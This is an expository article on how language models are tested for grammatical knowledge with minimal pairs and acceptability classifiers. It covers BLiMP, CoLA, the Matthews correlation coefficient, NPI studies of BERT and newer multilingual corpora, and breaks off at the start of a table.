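# Minimal-pair acceptability tests of language models and their uneven coverage of grammar

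## Acceptability judgments, minimal pairs and language models

A minimal-pair test measures what a language model has learned about grammar. The tester takes two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, one that native speakers accept and one that they reject, and the model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. *BLiMP* (2019), by Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, presented the best-known collection of such pairs, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which has 67,000 pairs in English. The best model they tested came close to human accuracy on agreement (*these casseroles disgust*, not *disgusts*) but fell well short of it in some other areas, such as expressions of quantity and the limits on how English forms questions. Researchers have since extended the method to Russian, Quebec French and more than a hundred other languages, according to *LLM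 Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026).

### Why linguists ask speakers for judgments

The method comes from linguistics, where much of the evidence consists of judgments about whether sentences are acceptable. For example, "There are three green books on the table" is acceptable, but "There are green three books on the table" is not. Gross, who gives this example in *Linguistic Judgments As Evidence*, credits Noam Chomsky's work with making such judgments central to the field. Earlier American linguists mostly distrusted them and studied what people actually said.

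Linguists ask people to judge sentences because recordings of speech don't provide all the evidence they need. A good sentence with a slightly complicated structure may never turn up in recordings, and its absence doesn't show that speakers cannot say it, since a sentence may be missing for many reasons, including chance. As Schütze (2019) points out in *The empirical base of linguistics*, recorded speech is also full of slips and unfinished utterances, which are hard to tell from sentences the speaker would stand by. A linguist who asks for judgments can choose the sentences, including the bad ones, and change one thing at a time. Schütze lists a further, more contested reason, which is that a judgment takes the sentence out of conversation and so brings its structure into view. That argument works only for people who already think of grammar as a mental capacity separate from the rest of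 language use.

In his book, first published in 1996, Schütze also criticizes at length how linguists gathered this evidence. They often consulted only themselves, even though they had theories to defend. Gross describes two later checks by Jon Sprouse and colleagues that nonetheless supported most of the judgments they tested. In the first, 440 people with no stake in the theories judged all 469 rated sentences from a syntax textbook, and 98% of the textbook's judgments held up. The second tested 300 judgments drawn at random from a leading journal, and 95% held up. Nearly all such checks concern English, however. Sprouse and Diogo Almeida also compared methods of collecting judgments. The most sensitive was forced choice, in which a person must pick the better of two sentences, much the same task that a minimal-pair test gives a language model. With this method, 11 participants were enough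 for an 80% chance of detecting a strong contrast.

### Acceptability and grammaticality

Acceptability is how natural or possible a sentence seems to native speakers. Grammaticality is whether the sentence conforms to the rules of a grammar. Speakers can report acceptability, which *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes as an observable property. Linguists cannot observe grammaticality, so they infer it, mainly from acceptability. In an analogy Schütze borrows from Chomsky, a litmus test gives a chemist evidence that something is an acid, but chemistry does not define an acid as whatever turns litmus paper red.

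The two can come apart. Take this sentence:

> The cat that the dog that the man hit chased meowed.

Most readers will reject the sentence "The cat that the dog that the man hit chased meowed", or at least give up on it. Yet it only applies an ordinary rule of English twice, putting "the dog that the man hit" inside "The cat that the dog chased meowed", and both of those are fine on their own. The usual explanation is that the reader must keep three subjects in memory before reaching the first verb. Linguists therefore call the sentence grammatical but unacceptable. People also sometimes accept a sentence that breaks a rule because they don't notice the violation.

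Acceptability also comes in degrees, and speakers disagree about sentences in the middle of the scale. Linguists still dispute whether grammaticality has degrees too. Published work does not always distinguish the two terms. Schütze calls "grammaticality judgment" a misnomer but uses it throughout his book because it is the usual term. Warstadt and colleagues write of contrasts in acceptability but label their first example "grammatical" and "ungrammatical".

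### What a minimal pair holds constant

That first example is the following pair. The asterisk is the linguist's mark for a bad sentence.

> The cats annoy Tim.
> \*The cats annoys Tim.

Both sentences have four words and describe some cats and an irritated man. They differ only in the verb, which has an *s* in the second sentence and so does not agree with its plural subject. If speakers accept the first and reject the second, the reason cannot be that the second is longer, sillier, or about something less familiar.

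Linguists also use the term "minimal pair" when both sentences are acceptable. Gross gives the example of "John is eager to please" and "John is easy to please", which differ in who does the pleasing. In tests of language models, one sentence in the pair is always meant to be unacceptable.

The control is good but imperfect, because "annoy" and "annoys" are still different words and one may be more common than the other. Warstadt and colleagues partly address this problem in their tests of agreement between words like *that* and their nouns. Some pairs change the noun ("that chair" against "that chairs") and others change the first word ("that chair" against "those chair"). A model that only favoured the more common noun would have no advantage on the second kind.

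### How a language model gives a sentence a probability

A language model assigns probabilities to strings of words. Most current models learn to do this by predicting the next token, meaning a word or a piece of a word, over a very large amount of text. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. (In practice, researchers add logarithms, which is equivalent.) Suppose that after "The cats" a model gives "annoy" a probability of 1 in 1,000 and "annoys" 1 in 20,000, and that "Tim" is equally likely after either. "The cats annoy Tim" is then twenty times as probable as "The cats annoys Tim", so the model passes, even though its training did not label sentences as acceptable or unacceptable.

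Probability is generally a poor measure of acceptability. Every extra word lowers a sentence's probability, and so does every rare word. Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was very improbable when he coined it, yet speakers recognise it as well formed. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, discuss the opposite case, "The key to the cabinets are on the table". It breaks the agreement rule, but people often make this mistake because the plural "cabinets" comes right before the verb. Such a sentence may well be more common than a correct sentence with an unusual meaning.

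Why, then, should comparing probabilities within a pair reveal anything about grammar? For years researchers gave only brief and informal answers. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, worked one out. They treat a sentence as the product of two things: the message someone wanted to convey, and whether that person put it into words without an error. Under their assumptions, the probabilities of the two members of a pair are roughly

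> log P(grammatical sentence) ≈ log P(message)
> log P(ungrammatical sentence) ≈ log P(message) + log ε + log A

Here ε is the small probability of an error, and A accounts for the other messages that a similar error could have garbled. They assume A is about the same from pair to pair. Subtracting one line from the other cancels the message term and leaves a difference that depends on the error.

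If the two sentences in a pair express different messages, the probabilities of those messages don't cancel out in the comparison. GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", although only the second is grammatical. Changing the noun also changes the message, and people have far more occasion to mention one moon than several. A fair comparison would pair "The moons emerge" with an ungrammatical version of the same message.

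The same reasoning predicts that probability will do badly at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when they do not come in pairs, and Hu and colleagues found that it does. They pooled the sentences of five English datasets and asked how often a randomly chosen grammatical sentence would outscore a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, where chance is 50%. The figure never rose above 75% for GPT-2 or the much larger Llama-3-70B, even with several corrections for length and word frequency. On ordinary pair comparisons, the two models were right about 80% of the time.

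Some critics regard this as a failure of the models. Evelina Leivada and colleagues argued in 2024 that people can judge a sentence on its own, so a model that needs a comparison already differs from people. Hu and colleagues reply that one should expect poor sorting from a system that has to track what people are likely to say as well as how they say it. This seems right, and it explains why raw probability is the wrong tool for judging single sentences, but it does not show that the knowledge behind the pair results resembles a speaker's. There is some evidence that the models contain more information about grammar than their probabilities show. Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal states of several models, using ordinary sentences and randomly damaged copies of them. The classifier separated good sentences from bad ones better than probability did on sets of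 human-labelled English sentences.

### Two ways of testing a model

One way around the problem with single sentences is to train the model on acceptability judgments. Researchers usually use the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), which holds over 10,000 labelled sentences from linguistics publications. They train the model as an acceptability classifier, which labels a single sentence as acceptable or unacceptable, and then test it on sentences it has not seen.

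BLiMP takes the other approach. Warstadt and colleagues tested models trained on ordinary text rather than acceptability data, and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two sentences in a minimal pair.

Warstadt and colleagues point out that when a classifier does well, it is impossible to separate what the underlying model had already learned from what it learned from the labels. Comparing minimal pairs avoids this problem, but the result depends entirely on the quality of the pair and does not show whether either sentence is acceptable by itself. A classifier's 80% on CoLA and a language model's 80% on BLiMP therefore measure different things and are not interchangeable.

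### The 12 phenomena in BLiMP

BLiMP divides its pairs into 12 phenomena, which are broad areas of grammar, and these into 67 paradigms. Each paradigm covers one specific contrast and has 1,000 pairs, which a script generated from templates. The table gives the number of paradigms and one example pair for each phenomenon.

| Phenomenon | Paradigms | What it concerns | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
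| Anaphor agreement | 2 | A reflexive pronoun such as "herself" must match the word it refers back to, for instance in gender or number | Katherine can't help herself. | Katherine can't help himself. |
| Argument structure | 9 | Which subjects, objects and other complements a verb allows | Rose wasn't disturbing Mark. | Rose wasn't boasting Mark. |
| Binding | 7 | Where in the sentence a reflexive pronoun can find the word it refers back to | Carlos said that Lori helped him. ("Him" can be Carlos.) | Carlos said that Lori helped himself. |
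| Control/raising | 5 | Differences among expressions that take an infinitive, such as "fun" and "unlikely" | Julia wasn't fun to talk to. | Julia wasn't unlikely to talk to. |
| Determiner-noun agreement | 8 | "This", "that", "these" and "those" must match their noun in number | Rachelle had bought that chair. | Rachelle had bought that chairs. |
| Ellipsis | 2 | Which words a speaker can leave out | Brad passed one big museum and Eva passed several. | Brad passed one museum and Eva passed several big. |
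| Filler-gap | 7 | The link between a moved phrase, such as a question word, and the position where one understands it | Brett knew what many waiters find. | Brett knew that many waiters find. |
| Island effects | 8 | Parts of a sentence ("islands") out of which a phrase cannot move | Who will Elizabeth and Gregory cure? | Who will Elizabeth cure and Gregory? |
| Irregular forms | 2 | The use of irregular past participles such as "broken" | Aaron broke the unicycle. | Aaron broken the unicycle. |
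| NPI licensing | 7 | Negative polarity items (NPIs), words such as "any" and "ever", need a negative or similar environment | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. |
| Quantifiers | 4 | Where certain expressions of quantity can stand | There aren't many lights darkening. | There aren't all lights darkening. |
| Subject-verb agreement | 6 | A present-tense verb must match its subject in number | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. |

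In the binding pair, "himself" must refer to someone in its own clause, and the only candidate is Lori. The example assumes that Lori is a woman; BLiMP relies on stereotyped names in this way. In the filler-gap pair, "find" has no object after it, and "what" can supply one but "that" cannot. An island effect restricts the same kind of filler-gap link. In the acceptable sentence of the island pair, "who" is the whole object of "cure". In the unacceptable one, "who" has moved out of a longer object, "who and Gregory", and left Gregory behind, which English does not allow. Binding and NPIs belong to what linguists call the syntax-semantics interface, where acceptability depends on meaning as well as form.

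BLiMP's category labels are also broader than what the categories test, as Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge. Both sentences of a pair must be equally long by their way of counting, and ellipsis shortens a sentence, so BLiMP covers only special cases of ellipsis within noun phrases. Chomsky's binding theory has three principles, and BLiMP tests only aspects of the first, so a model with a high score on "binding" has done well on seven particular contrasts. The irregular forms leave out mistakes like "breaked" because some models have no such word in their vocabulary. Some other parts of English grammar do not appear in the table at all.

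Coverage can be much thinner in other languages. MultiBLiMP, a collection for 101 languages, tests Ukrainian only on subject-verb agreement, and *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) notes that current models already handle that contrast well. A good score is therefore weak evidence about the many other points of Ukrainian grammar on which a model might fail. The English tests cover more, but they too are limited to the grammar that someone has managed to put into pairs, so it is unclear how much they can show about a model's grammar as a whole.

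## Classifiers trained on acceptability judgments

Before BLiMP, CoLA was the main resource for testing a model on many areas of English grammar at once. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018) introduced it in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* and trained several classifiers on it. Results from BLiMP later contradicted some conclusions from work of this kind, most clearly those about verbs and their objects. The difference is probably due in part to training the classifiers on acceptability judgments.

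### Where the sentences and labels come from

CoLA has 10,657 English sentences from 23 linguistics publications, and about 70% are acceptable. The three largest sources are an undergraduate syntax textbook (1,965 sentences), Beth Levin's reference book on classes of English verbs (1,459) and John Ross's 1967 dissertation on islands (1,029). Linguists invent such examples to support an argument, so an unacceptable one usually has a single fault and closely resembles an acceptable one. Each label is the original author's printed judgment. Fewer than 3% of the examples had an in-between mark, and Warstadt and colleagues dropped those marked "?" and counted those marked "??" as unacceptable.

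They also left out four kinds of unacceptable sentence. Some are odd only because of how the world works ("Bill fell off the ladder in an hour"). Others break an explicitly taught rule, such as the one against ending a sentence with a preposition, or contain an impossible word ("This train is arrivable"). The fourth kind is fine as a string of words but cannot have the meaning the linguist intended. "He loves John" is acceptable unless "he" is John, and a classifier given only the words cannot determine which reading to judge. BLiMP leaves out two of the three principles of binding theory for the same reason.

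To test whether other speakers agreed with the labels, Warstadt and colleagues asked five linguistics doctoral students, all native speakers, to judge 200 of the sentences. On average, a student agreed with 86% of the labels, and the majority verdict contradicted 13% of them. Scanning errors explain perhaps one or two of those 13 percentage points. The researchers attributed the rest to missing context and dialect differences. Jon Sprouse and colleagues found higher agreement, 95%, when they checked judgments from a leading journal, but their participants compared two sentences at a time, which is probably easier than judging one alone.

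The corpus has two parts. Seventeen of the publications supply 8,551 sentences for training, 527 for development (adjusting and analysing the classifier) and 530 for the final test. The other six supply 516 sentences for development and 533 for testing, but none for training. A classifier that does well on the first part and badly on the second has learned patterns from its sources that do not hold for English in general.

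### How a pretrained model becomes a classifier

A neural network cannot learn English from 8,551 sentences, so researchers start with one that has already been trained on a large amount of text. This network, the encoder, turns a sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers. A much smaller network uses the list to estimate the probability that the sentence is acceptable. Training on the labelled sentences adjusts the weights to bring each estimate closer to its label.

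The encoder in the 2018 work was a BiLSTM, a network that processes a sentence word by word in both directions. Warstadt and colleagues first trained it to tell real sentences in the British National Corpus from fakes, which they made by scrambling words or sampling from a language model. They then froze its weights, so training on the CoLA labels changed only the small network on top.

Researchers usually treated GPT and BERT, which OpenAI and Google released in 2018 after training them on far more text, differently. To make a classifier, they added a single output layer and let the CoLA training adjust the whole model, a procedure called fine-tuning. Because fine-tuning changes the pretrained model, the model's score may partly reflect what it learned from CoLA rather than from pretraining.

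### The Matthews correlation coefficient

Because about 70% of CoLA is acceptable, a program that answered "acceptable" every time would be right about 70% of the time. Researchers therefore prefer to report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely a classifier's answers follow the labels. It runs from −1 to 1, and answers that have nothing to do with the labels score about 0, however many of the sentences are acceptable. The formula is

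> MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN are the numbers of acceptable and unacceptable sentences that the classifier labels correctly. FP is the number of unacceptable sentences it labels acceptable, and FN is the number of acceptable sentences it labels unacceptable.

Take 100 sentences, 70 acceptable and 30 not. Suppose a classifier gets 60 of the acceptable ones right and 15 of the unacceptable ones. Then TP = 60, FN = 10, TN = 15 and FP = 15, and

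> MCC = (60 × 15 − 15 × 10) / √(75 × 70 × 30 × 25) = 750 / 1,984 ≈ 0.38

Its accuracy is 75%, only five points better than always answering "acceptable". That strategy has an MCC of 0 by convention, because the numerator and denominator are both zero. A classifier that got 62 acceptable and 20 unacceptable sentences right would have an accuracy of 82% and an MCC of about 0.56.

### Results by grammatical feature

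CoLA's labels do not record which part of grammar a sentence illustrates. Warstadt and Bowman (2019), in *Linguistic Analysis of Pretrained Sentence Encoders with Acceptability Judgments*, added that information for all 1,043 sentences in its development set. One of the two researchers, a trained linguist, marked each sentence for 13 major features, such as questions or unusual argument structure, and for 59 finer ones. Sentences had just over three major features on average.

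They then trained classifiers on three encoders, with 20 training runs for each. The mean MCC on the test set was 0.320 for the BiLSTM, 0.528 for GPT and 0.582 for BERT, excluding five BERT runs that failed completely. For comparison, the five doctoral students averaged 0.697. By the time of the BLiMP paper, classifiers built on BERT and newer models could match or exceed an individual person's agreement with CoLA.

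Warstadt and Bowman broke down the results of the three classifiers, BERT, GPT and a BiLSTM, by grammatical feature. All three did best on simple sentences like "Bo ate an apple". They also did fairly well on sentences with unusual argument structure, such as passives ("The book was read") and verbs with two objects ("Sue gave Dan a book"). All three had difficulty with questions and relative clauses. In "What do you think I ate?", "what" is the object of "ate", at the other end of the sentence, and Warstadt and Bowman suggest that such distant links cause the difficulty. BERT and GPT did far better than the BiLSTM on some of these links, including the one between a reflexive and the word it refers to ("Bo tries to love himself"), but they had almost no advantage on optional modifiers ("Sue exercises in the morning").

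The number of sentences behind each result varies a great deal, as these counts from the development set show.

| Feature | Sentences out of 1,043 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Argument types (which complements a verb takes) | 428 | 41% |
| Argument alternations (passives, added or dropped objects) | 421 | 40% |
| Questions and relative clauses | 222 | 21% |
| Binding | 121 | 12% |
| of which reflexives | 60 | 6% |
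| NPIs, together with "free-choice" uses of words like "any" | 29 | 3% |
| Islands | 22 | 2% |

Warstadt and Bowman did not discuss any feature with fewer than 50 sentences. This excluded islands and NPIs, two of the areas where models later did worst on BLiMP. Their set has 22 island sentences, compared with 8,000 island pairs in BLiMP.

Even the larger groups are not controlled tests. A feature marks that a construction is present, but that construction may not be the reason for the label. For instance, "The argument was summed by the coach up" is passive, but it is unacceptable because of the position of "up". Features also occur together because of where the sentences came from. Embedded questions and ellipsis often do so because one source is an article about that combination ("I saw someone, but I don't know who").

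### What the labels contribute

The main objection to this approach is still that a classifier's score mixes what the model had already learned with what it learned from the labels. For example, a classifier that correctly rejects "Rose wasn't boasting Mark" may have learned to do so from CoLA, whose sources include over a thousand of Levin's examples of which verbs can appear in which constructions.

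Failures are just as hard to interpret. A model might have learned from ordinary text the limits on how English questions can be formed, but the classifier might still fail because it had too few labelled examples to use that information. Warstadt and Bowman acknowledge both possibilities.

One result suggests that classifiers learn less grammar from the labels than one might fear. In the CoLA paper, Warstadt and colleagues trained classifiers on random subsets of 100 to 8,551 sentences. With only 300 sentences, fewer than 100 of them unacceptable, the classifiers learned much of what they learned from all 8,551. It is hard to believe that a classifier could learn English grammar from so few unacceptable sentences, so most of the relevant information must already have been in the encoder. If so, the classifier mainly learns from the labels which distinction to report.

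This is a good argument about the overall score. It is weaker for any single area of grammar, because performance kept improving roughly with the logarithm of the number of labels, and CoLA spreads those labels unevenly. There is also direct evidence that the classifiers specialised. The best one fell from an MCC of 0.341 on the 17 publications used in training to 0.281 on the other six, and another fell from 0.300 to 0.135, while the doctoral students did better on those six. However, the size of the drop depends on which publications are held out, and it disappeared in one of five random regroupings.

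### The disagreement over argument structure

If the labels do matter, the effect should be greatest on argument structure, where CoLA has the most examples. The two approaches also disagree on argument structure. Warstadt and Bowman concluded that it was one of the models' strengths, while BLiMP's results put it among the weaker areas. In the BLiMP paper, Warstadt and colleagues note the contradiction and point out that Warstadt and Bowman trained their classifiers on CoLA, much of which concerns argument structure.

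An experiment in the original CoLA paper gives this explanation some support. Warstadt and colleagues generated small sets of very simple sentences, each testing one contrast. One set contrasted verbs like "pop", which allow both "Kelly popped the bubble" and "The bubble popped", with verbs like "blow", which allow "Kelly blew the bubble" but not "The bubble blew". They compared their CoLA-trained classifiers with a language model that used the labels only to set the cut-off score above which a sentence counted as acceptable.

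On these verbs, the trained classifiers had MCCs between 0.45 and 0.63, and the language model had 0.27. On subject-verb agreement, the language model had 0.60 and the classifiers had between 0.10 and 0.30. Argument alternations appear in about 40% of CoLA's development sentences, and errors in the form of a word in only about 6%, so the classifiers did better where they had more relevant labels. Simple questions like "What did John fry?" don't fit this pattern, because the language model was far ahead on them too, even though question-like sentences make up a fifth of the development set. The systems also differed in ways other than their use of labels.

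The disagreement is also smaller than it sounds, because the best model in each study performed fairly close to its own average on argument structure. When Warstadt and Bowman call argument structure strong, they mean that the classifiers did about as well on those sentences as on CoLA as a whole, where BERT was still clearly behind people. In BLiMP, the best model, GPT-2, got 78% of the argument-structure pairs right and 82% of all pairs. The categories also differ, since Warstadt and Bowman's includes any sentence with the relevant construction, while every pair in BLiMP's depends on what a particular verb allows. Training on labels plausibly explains part of the disagreement, but nobody has shown that it explains all of it. Testing that would require comparing the same model on the same sentences with and without training on the labels.

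### Five ways of testing BERT on one phenomenon

*Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language* (Warstadt, Cao and colleagues, 2019) tested BERT on negative polarity items (NPIs) by applying five methods to the same set of generated sentences and comparing the conclusions.

Linguists call the word or structure that makes a negative polarity item (NPI) such as "ever" acceptable its licensor. The NPI must also fall within the licensor's scope, the part of the sentence it affects. The researchers generated 136,000 sentences covering nine kinds of licensing environment, including negation, conditionals, questions and superlatives. For eight of the nine, they used a 2×2×2 design, which produces eight versions of each sentence by independently varying three things (whether there is a licensor, whether there is an NPI, and whether the NPI or its replacement is in the right place). For example, "that"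 replaces the licensor "whether", and "often" replaces the NPI "ever".

| Licensor | NPI | In scope | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | Those boys wonder whether the doctors ever went to an art gallery. |
| yes | yes | no | \*Those boys ever wonder whether the doctors went to an art gallery. |
| yes | no | yes | Those boys wonder whether the doctors often went to an art gallery. |
| yes | no | no | Those boys often wonder whether the doctors went to an art gallery. |
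| no | yes | yes | \*Those boys say that the doctors ever went to an art gallery. |
| no | yes | no | \*Those boys ever say that the doctors went to an art gallery. |
| no | no | yes | Those boys say that the doctors often went to an art gallery. |
| no | no | no | Those boys often say that the doctors went to an art gallery. |

The eight sentences contain five minimal pairs. In three pairs the sentences differ in whether there is an NPI, in one in whether there is a licensor, and in one in scope. Simple yes-no questions allow no change of scope, so they have only four versions and two pairs.

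The first three methods in the next table use a classifier trained on acceptability labels, either from CoLA or from the NPI sentences themselves. The cloze test uses no such labels. It hides the one word that differs between the two sentences and compares the probabilities BERT gives to the two candidates, which is close to BERT's original training task. Probing tests whether features of the sentence can be recovered from BERT's internal representations, and the researchers tried it on BERT with and without fine-tuning.

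| Method | What counts as success | Result for BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence classification | The classifier labels each sentence correctly (scored by MCC) | 1.0 when trained and tested on the same environment; when tested on an environment left out of training, from 0.58 (simple questions) to above 0.9 (conditionals, negation with "not") |
| Absolute minimal pair | The classifier labels both sentences of a pair correctly | Nearly perfect for pairs that differ in the NPI, worse for licensor and scope |
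| Gradient minimal pair | The classifier gives the acceptable sentence the higher score | Nearly perfect for almost everything |
| Cloze test | BERT gives the acceptable word the higher probability | 76% to 93% for the NPI, depending on the environment; much more variable for the licensor |
| Feature probing | A small classifier detects the licensor, the NPI and whether the NPI is in scope | Nearly perfect for the presence of a licensor, inconsistent for scope |

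BERT appears to have mastered NPIs on the gradient test but not on the absolute test, even though both use the same classifier and the same pairs. Suppose the classifier gives the good sentence a 90% chance of being acceptable and the bad one 60%. It passes the gradient test because it ranks the good sentence higher, but it fails the absolute test because it also labels the bad sentence acceptable. BERT scored near the maximum on the gradient test in almost every environment, so that test could not show which environments were harder.

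In probing, a baseline that ignores word order was also nearly perfect at detecting a licensor, so BERT's success at this task is weak evidence that it knows syntax. Detecting scope requires at least word order, and BERT was less reliable at it.

Some of the variation may come from the sentences rather than from BERT. The cloze test gave low scores for detecting licensors such as "every", but when Warstadt and colleagues showed a sample of the sentences to native speakers, a majority accepted only 55% of the supposedly acceptable ones in that group. The study still supports the general lesson that a high score by one method may hide differences that a stricter one would reveal, and that a low score may mean only that the test was too strict to detect what the model had learned.

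BLiMP's own findings come from models that were not trained on acceptability labels, as in the cloze test. The models only had to rank two sentences, as in the gradient test.

### QFrCoLA and other recent work

Researchers have since built corpora like CoLA for Swedish, Italian, Russian, Chinese, Norwegian, Japanese and Quebec French. The Quebec French corpus, *QFrCoLA* (Beauchemin and Khoury, 2025), is one of the largest. It has 25,153 sentences from the online language guide of the Office québécois de la langue française, the provincial body responsible for French, plus a harder test set of 2,675 sentences from a journal of the Académie française in Paris.

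QFrCoLA takes its labels from both institutions' published examples of what to write and what to avoid, so unlike CoLA, it measures whether sentences follow prescriptive advice. Plenty of people presumably say "rencontrer les besoins", modelled on English "meet the needs", but the guide rejects it in favour of "répondre aux besoins". Warstadt and colleagues removed such prescriptive cases from CoLA because they are not evidence of what speakers find natural. Beauchemin and Khoury themselves call QFrCoLA's labels normative.

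Each of the eight languages had its own fine-tuned BERT-type model. The mean MCC on the test sets was 0.58 for French and 0.54 for English, but only 0.38 for Russian and 0.07 for Japanese. In Italian, where 84% of the test sentences are acceptable, the model's accuracy was slightly below that of always answering "acceptable", yet its MCC was 0.45, which shows why researchers don't rely on accuracy. On sentences from the Académie française, the French model's MCC fell to 0.29. A similar drop appeared in the first CoLA experiments, and both suggest that classifiers learn patterns specific to the sources of their training sentences.

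Beauchemin and Khoury also tried larger language models, most with around 7 billion parameters, without training them on acceptability. Every model's test-set MCC was within 0.13 of zero in all eight languages, and the researchers conclude that these models do not seem to have learned to judge acceptability. That conclusion is too strong, because they used a standard software tool designed for models trained to decide whether one statement follows from another, and the near-zero scores may reflect the tool more than the models. Wang and colleagues also caution that asking a model directly about a sentence can underestimate what it has learned.

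Other results on CoLA are better, at least for a stronger model. *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs* (2025) reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 0.895 for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and 0.671 for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B, without any CoLA training. If F1 refers to the acceptable class, as it usually does, always answering "acceptable" would score about 0.82 on these sentences, so GPT-4o-mini was well above this baseline and Llama was below it. Comparing the sentences with each other in a tournament raised the scores to 0.928 and 0.831, which put Llama barely above the baseline.

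*QFrBLiMP* (Beauchemin et al., 2026), a newer test of Quebec French, uses minimal pairs, and its results look quite different from QFrCoLA's. It finds that larger models have better command of the grammar, but all the models fail on phenomena that require a deep understanding of meaning. As with BERT and NPIs, how much grammar the models appear to have learned depends heavily on how they are tested.

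Some recent corpora don't use linguists' examples. *DaLA* (2025), a Danish corpus, takes ordinary sentences and adds errors modelled on real mistakes, recording the type of each error along with the label. This makes it easy to add more sentences and lets the builders choose which errors to include.

Researchers also use trained classifiers to measure how grammatical a model's own writing is. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) tracks how a model's grammar improves during training by splitting its texts into sentences, scoring each with a second model fine-tuned to judge acceptability, and averaging the scores. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the second model learned grammar from ordinary text or from the labels, as long as its judgments are accurate.

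Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on randomly damaged sentences, which makes it possible to study what a model learned from ordinary text without using linguists' labels. The classifier's training data contains nothing specifically about islands or argument structure, so success on CoLA or BLiMP cannot come from labelled examples of those contrasts. The classifier was also worse than probability at picking the more plausible of two grammatical sentences, so it does not just detect unlikely sentences.

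The classifier worked to some extent even in languages it had not been trained on. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, the English-trained classifier ranked a random acceptable Italian sentence above a random unacceptable one 70% of the time, compared with 56% for probability. Probability was still more accurate on Dutch minimal pairs, at 86% compared with 84% for the classifier.

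## How BLiMP generates its sentence pairs

Warstadt and colleagues generated BLiMP's 67,000 sentence pairs from templates, one for each of its 67 paradigms. A linguist wrote each template, and a script filled it in 1,000 times with words from a labelled vocabulary. If the template or the labels are faulty, the two sentences in a pair may differ in more than the intended point of grammar, and a model may then pass or fail because of the extra difference.

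### From template to finished pair

Each paradigm starts with a contrast that linguists already recognise, such as the rule that "that" goes with singular nouns and "those" with plural ones. Nearly all the phenomena in BLiMP come up in syntax textbooks. The template gives the order of the phrases in the acceptable and unacceptable sentences, and the script fills it with words from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. According to Warstadt and colleagues, the items carry labels for morphology (for example, whether a noun is singular or plural), syntax (whether a verb takes an object) and meaning (whether a noun refers to something animate).

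One of the pairs on determiner-noun agreement is

> Craig explored that grocery store.
> \*Craig explored that grocery stores.

The table shows a simplified version of the template. The last column gives invented examples of what the script might produce if it did not use the labels.

| Slot | What the script needs | Choice | Possible result without the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | A verb that takes an object | explored | Craig slept that grocery store. |
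| Subject | Someone or something that can do what the verb describes | Craig | The spoon explored that grocery store. |
| Object | A noun that makes sense as the object of this verb | grocery store | Craig explored that sneeze. |
| Determiner | "This", "that", "these" or "those", matching the object in number | that | Craig explored those grocery store. |

The checks ensure that the "good" sentence is good. The script makes the bad one by changing "store" to "stores" and keeping everything else the same. A "bad" sentence may also turn out to be fine. "Sheep" has the same form in the singular and the plural, so changing its number in "Craig washed that sheep" would produce two identical sentences. A template for this contrast has to avoid such nouns.

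Other templates specify less of the sentence. In the NPI pair "The truck has clearly tipped over" and "The truck has ever tipped over", the template specifies only that a verb phrase must follow the adverb. The script can pick any verb in the vocabulary and then adds whatever that verb requires, such as an object or a clause. Sentences in the same paradigm can therefore have quite different structures, but both sentences in a pair always have the same verb phrase.

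### Why the sentences are artificial

Warstadt and colleagues say they generated the sentences because they needed many unacceptable examples of each contrast and wanted to control everything except the contrast. Ordinary text is a poor source of unacceptable sentences, and even CoLA has few examples of some contrasts, such as islands.

Researchers had already tried to make unacceptable sentences out of real ones. In 2016, Tal Linzen and colleagues took sentences from Wikipedia and changed the number of the verb. This works well for subject-verb agreement, but no equally simple change would produce, say, an island violation. Jey Han Lau and colleagues machine-translated sentences from the British National Corpus into another language and back. The results contained a wide variety of errors, but the researchers could not control which errors appeared or how many each sentence contained.

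Earlier datasets were also generated from templates, but with much smaller vocabularies. Two of them used fewer than 200 words each. BLiMP's larger vocabulary includes verbs with 11 different patterns of complements, which allows more varied sentences.

Another advantage is that anyone can rerun the published script with different words. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) did this for networks trained only on English that parents speak to their children. They restricted the vocabulary so that the test would not depend on words missing from the networks' training data. With a fixed list of sentences, they would have had to discard every pair that contained an unfamiliar word.

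### The format rules

The two sentences in a pair must have the same length and differ in at most one vocabulary item. Without the length rule, a model would tend to assign the shorter sentence a higher probability regardless of grammar.

Warstadt and colleagues count length in vocabulary entries, which can contain more than one word. "Visit" and "drop by" are one entry each, so a pair that swaps them counts as equal in length even though one sentence is a word longer. The researchers report that such differences generally fall at random across the acceptable and unacceptable sentences. If so, they add noise to the scores but should not favour either kind of sentence.

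A pair can also differ in word order. For example:

> It's herself who Karen criticized.
> \*It's herself who criticized Karen.

These sentences contain the same words, so a model cannot choose between them by preferring the one with more common words. The published data mark such paradigms as "lexically identical". Other pairs change a word as well as the order. For example, "Joel discovered the vase that Patricia might take" is acceptable, and "Joel discovered what Patricia might take the vase" is not. Both sentences have eight words, and their vocabulary differs only in "that" and "what". But "the vase" has also moved to the end, so they look much less alike than two sentences that differ only in "store" and "stores". The rules also exclude some grammar from BLiMP, including most kinds of ellipsis.

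### Complementary paradigms

BLiMP often tests the same rule with more than one paradigm. Determiner-noun agreement has eight, one for each combination of three choices: whether the noun or the determiner changes, whether the noun has a regular plural, and whether an adjective comes between the two words.

| Word that changes | Plural | Adjective | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
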